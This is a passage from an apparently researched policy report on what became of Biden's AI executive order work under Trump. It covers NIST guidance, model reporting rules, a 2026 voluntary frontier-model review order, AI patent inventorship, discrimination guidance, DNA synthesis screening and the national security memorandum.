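| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Twelve risks of AI that produces text, images and other content, with suggested actions for each | Final since July 2024; no sign of revision or withdrawal |
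| Secure development practices (SP 800-218A) | Additions to NIST's guide to secure software, such as protecting training data and model weights | Final since July 2024; no sign of revision or withdrawal |
| Managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models (AI 800-1) | How developers of powerful models can anticipate, measure and reduce misuse | Second public draft, January 2025; no final version |

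The main evidence that the two final documents survived is that NIST has not announced otherwise. When NIST went through assignments from the AI Action Plan in a March 2026 presentation, it listed revising the AI Risk Management Framework but did not mention revising or withdrawing either document.

The Generative AI Profile's survival is the more surprising of the two. The twelve risks it lists include harmful bias, environmental impacts and threats to "information integrity", which covers misinformation. These closely match the topics that the action plan directed NIST to remove from the framework. The section 5 review covered the profile, and officials could easily have rescinded it. They may have left it alone because it is not binding. They may also be waiting for the new framework. NIST designed the profile as a companion to the old framework and will probably have to revise it to match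 the new one.

NIST issued the second draft of AI 800-1, on misuse, five days before Trump's inauguration and invited comments until March 15, 2025. The deadline passed while the section 5 review was under way. NIST's list of the center's news includes the second draft but no final version. NIST's March 2026 summary of the center's guidelines omits AI 800-1 but includes three later documents in the same series, on automated tests, statistics and monitoring models after release. NIST has probably abandoned the draft without formally withdrawing it, which it can do without explanation because the draft never took effect.

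The center has since returned to part of the subject, releasing a draft guide on November 24, 2026, to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Measuring uplift is one way to find out whether a model would help a novice make a chemical weapon. The draft could therefore replace some of AI 800-1's advice on testing, though AI 800-1 also covered what developers should do about the risks they find.

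NIST finished one assignment from EO 14110 after Trump revoked the order. In March 2025, it published final guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical technique for releasing statistics without exposing individuals' data.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed EO 14110, so the section 5 review did not cover it. Congress had required the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains. The framework advises organizations on how to govern their use of AI and how to identify, measure and manage its risks.

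The AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". EO 14179 had called for the plan, so the order led to the revision through the plan rather than through its review of agency actions.

NIST appears not to have published the revised framework, more than 16 months after the action plan. In March 2026 it still listed a revised framework among its future work, and in August its website described the revision as "in progress". The 2023 text remains available, with a notice about the coming changes.

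The revision could be small or large, depending on whether NIST counts passages about fairness as references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework recommends that organizations prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the people who manage AI risks, and NIST could delete that part without affecting much else. Fairness is harder to remove because the framework names it as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and states that AI without proper controls can amplify inequitable outcomes for individuals and communities. The 2020 act also limits NIST's choice, because Congress required the framework to define aspects of trustworthiness that include fairness and bias.

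## Rules, guidance and programs at other agencies

Outside OMB and NIST, agencies' work under EO 14110 ranged from a reporting requirement for AI developers to advice for landlords. Of the six cases below, the Patent Office's is the most clearly tied to EO 14179, because the office announced that it had changed its guidance to implement the order. Other presidential orders explain most of the remaining changes at least as well as EO 14179 does.

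| Work under EO 14110 | Clause | After January 2025 | Link to EO 14179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest AI models | Section 4.2 | Duty ended with the revocation; proposed rule never became final | None; the duty ended three days earlier |
| Patent guidance on AI-assisted inventions | Section 5.2(c) | Rescinded and replaced in November 2025 | Cited in the agency's announcement, but not in the formal notice |
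| Labor, housing and education guidance | Sections 6(b), 7.3 and 8(d) | Some withdrawn, some only taken offline | No clear link |
| Framework for screening DNA orders | Section 4.4(b) | Replaced by a stricter policy in November 2026 | None; the change came from EO 14292 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Section 5.2(a) | Continued | Indirect, through the AI Action Plan |
| National security memorandum on AI | Section 4.8 | No announced rescission | Separate review under EO 14148 |

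### Reports on the largest AI models

Section 4.2 of EO 14110 required companies to report safety test results until Trump revoked the order. This requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Companies training very powerful models, or planning to, also had to report how they protected the training process from intruders and who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

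The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast would need at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed turning the reporting duty into a regulation through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) traces the proposal to section 4.2 of Biden's order. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and each quarterly report would have covered plans for the next six months,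 according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). For computing clusters, it raised the network connection threshold from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300, which narrowed the requirement.

Commerce never finalized the proposed rule and does not appear to have formally withdrawn it, so the proposal has most likely lapsed. AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not finalized, but its entry is based on a copy from November 2024, so Commerce could have withdrawn the proposal later. A later administration could propose similar reporting requirements as long as Congress keeps the necessary Defense Production Act powers in force.

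On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on cybersecurity and advanced AI that gave the government a different way to learn about powerful models. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release such models widely, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The agencies had until August 1 to design it.

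Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose other organizations for early access.

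News reports, including PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), place the 30 days before public release. According to Morrison Foerster's more specific summary, the government gets access before release to "other trusted partners". Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

The framework in Trump's order resembles Biden's requirement only in part, although *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, describes it as a close match. Biden's order required companies to hand over information, starting while they were still training a model, and selected models by the amount of computing involved. Trump's order asks for access to the finished or nearly finished model and selects models by what they can do in cyberattacks. The newer framework is therefore a weaker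 legal duty, but the government could learn more from it because officials can test a model themselves.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models and called such oversight government overreach, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

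Later events make it harder to accept that the framework is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge how much choice developers have.

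### Patents on inventions made with AI

Section 5.2(c) of EO 14110 required the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to explain who counts as the inventor when someone uses AI to invent something. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, confirmed in 2022 that US law allows only humans, not AI systems, to be inventors. The harder issue is how much a human must contribute to an AI-assisted invention to count as its inventor.

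In its February 2024 guidance, the office answered this with the Pannu factors, named after a 1998 court case about joint inventors. As Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) summarizes them, an inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, make a contribution that is not minor compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known.

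In November 2025, USPTO rescinded that guidance "in its entirety" and replaced it with a Federal Register notice, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The office reasoned that the Pannu factors determine joint inventorship among several people, so they don't apply when one person works with an AI system. Examiners should instead apply the ordinary test of conception, which is whether the person formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The Pannu factors still apply when several people work together.

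Suppose a chemist working alone asks an AI system for molecules that might block a protein, picks one and modifies it. Under the 2024 guidance, an examiner would have considered whether her contribution was significant relative to the whole invention. Under the new guidance, the AI system is a tool like laboratory equipment, and the examiner considers only whether she conceived the molecule she claims. The patent office also presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so an examiner might never raise the issue.

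The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sports, where the rules stay the same but officials enforce them differently. They attribute it to the new administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions, and expect examiners to grant patents more readily. Their reading is persuasive, but applicants still face a risk. The notice accepts that AI can "generate ideas", but conception requires the idea to form in a human mind. If the chemist had taken the first molecule the system suggested, a court could still find that nobody had conceived it and invalidate her patent.

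The Federal Register notice does not mention EO 14179, but the office's public alert, also titled *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), states that the new guidance "implements Executive Order 14179". Since the original guidance came from EO 14110, the change meets both parts of the test for connecting it to the section 5 review. However, the alert describes EO 14179 too broadly, as covering policies "established under the prior administration" rather than only those adopted under Biden's AI order.

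### Guidance on AI and discrimination

Several clauses of EO 14110 dealt with AI and civil rights. Section 7.3 directed the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to explain how fair housing law applies to tenant screening and online advertising. Section 6(b) called for principles for employers, and section 8(d) called for resources on using AI in schools safely and without discrimination.

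The Labor Department, HUD and the Education Department all published AI guidance in 2024. Labor warned contractors that they remained responsible for discrimination caused by hiring tools they bought. HUD similarly warned landlords and screening companies about automated tenant scores. The Education Department produced a guide for software developers and a toolkit for school leaders.

A formal withdrawal makes an agency's position clear, but removing a document from a website is more ambiguous. An employer who finds a dead link cannot tell whether the agency has changed its reading of the law, is redesigning its site or has stopped working on the subject. The statutes apply in both cases, so an employer or landlord can still face a discrimination claim over an automated decision.

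HUD appears to have formally withdrawn its two documents in September 2025, along with other fair housing guidance unrelated to AI. The breadth of the withdrawal suggests that it came from a change in civil rights policy rather than from the section 5 review. In April 2025, Trump had ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcement against practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. Much of the concern about algorithms involves such effects.

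The Labor Department took its contractor guidance offline in early 2025, again more likely because of another order than because of EO 14179. On January 21, 2025, two days before signing EO 14179, Trump revoked the 1965 executive order that had given the department's contractor office its authority over race and sex discrimination. Much of the guidance lost its legal basis as a result.

The Education Department's AI guides also went offline in 2025, when the department closed the office that had written them. In July, following an April order on AI education, the department sent schools a letter on how they could spend federal grants on AI. The letter set out a new position on AI but did not formally withdraw the old guides.

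### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and some of it could help a malicious buyer build a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers can reduce this risk by comparing orders with known pathogen sequences and checking who the customer is. Biden's AI order covered synthetic DNA because AI could make such misuse easier.

Section 4.4(b) of Biden's order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a screening framework. The office released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 and revised it that September. From April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers would attest to their own compliance, and the government had no formal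 way to verify it.

That history also describes a test, published in May 2024, in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus even though screening should have raised concerns. An industry group called the result misleading because the companies knew the orders came from people linked to prominent laboratories. Even so, the test showed how much the system relied on suppliers' judgment about their customers.

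The framework survived the revocation of EO 14110, though not everyone was sure of this. The Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* for researchers and suppliers included an entry on whether the revocation had rescinded the framework.

Trump signed EO 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), nine days after the purchasing requirement was due to begin. Section 4(b) gave OSTP 90 days, until August 3, 2025, to "revise or replace" the Biden framework. The order does not cite EO 14179, and its main subject is research that makes pathogens more dangerous. It sets the goal of a "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening system, repeating the framework's language.

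OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the office in June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. In September, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's page on the old framework, still said an update would follow once the new framework was available.

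During the delay, researchers disagreed about whether the 2024 framework still applied. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as rescinded by EO 14292, while a legal article, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, describes it as in effect until OSTP revised it. The order's text supports the second reading, because an instruction to replace a policy does not cancel it in the meantime. The confusion mattered because universities had to decide whether to enforce purchasing rules that the White House had marked for replacement.

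The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. It is stricter than the Biden framework in most respects, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains:

- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, through screening software that NIST has verified.
- They must keep records for at least eight years, up from three.
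- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.
- Recipients of federal money who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy replaces the 2024 framework, but its requirements phase in and take full effect only in October 2027. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the health department's voluntary 2023 guidance will remain relevant until then because the new policy supersedes parts of it only once fully implemented.

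Like its predecessor, the policy applies only to federally funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that these buyers make up about three-quarters of the US customer base for synthetic DNA. This gives most suppliers a strong reason to comply, but a supplier that serves only private customers has little incentive to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to close this gap and points to bipartisan bills in both chambers.

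### The National AI Research Resource pilot

Training and studying large AI models take more computing power than most universities can afford. Section 5.2(a) of EO 14110 required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing time, data and models. Congress had already created a task force in 2020 to plan such a resource.

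NSF launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and about two dozen companies and nonprofits. Researchers apply for computing time and other resources that the partners contribute. The pilot continued after Trump revoked Biden's order. Later in 2025, after the AI Action Plan had endorsed the resource, NSF invited proposals for a center to run it, with up to $35 million in funding, to begin turning the pilot into a lasting program.

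The pilot fits the goals of EO 14179 because it gives American researchers more computing power and imposes no duties on companies. It still lacked a firm legal basis when Trump took office. The previous Congress had ended in January 2025 without passing the CREATE AI Act, which would have established the resource in law.

### The national security memorandum

Section 4.8 of EO 14110 required White House officials to draft a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work, which the order's other rules on government AI mostly did not cover. Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024. It called for agencies to adopt AI faster and made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for voluntary testing of private companies' models. A companion framework prohibited some uses, such as removing human control from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

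Section 3(c) of EO 14148 put the AI memorandum under a separate review. The national security adviser had 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to examine every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend which ones Trump should rescind. The adviser did not publish the recommendations, and the White House does not appear to have announced that the AI memorandum was rescinded. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the memorandum is still in force, because presidents can replace such documents with classified ones.

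The section 5 review arguably covered the memorandum too, since it resulted from EO 14110. But section 5(a) relies on agency heads to make the changes, and they cannot rescind a president's memorandum. The review could more easily have led to changes in the policies that agencies wrote to carry out the memorandum.

### Reversals that section 5 did not cover

Soon after EO 14179, two agencies also reversed AI policies that fell outside the section 5 review because they had not been issued under EO 14110. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries into groups with different limits on exports of advanced AI chips. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule was based on the Export Control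 Reform Act of 2018, so section 5(a) did not apply. In late January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on AI in hiring, which it had published in 2022 and 2023, before Biden signed his AI order.
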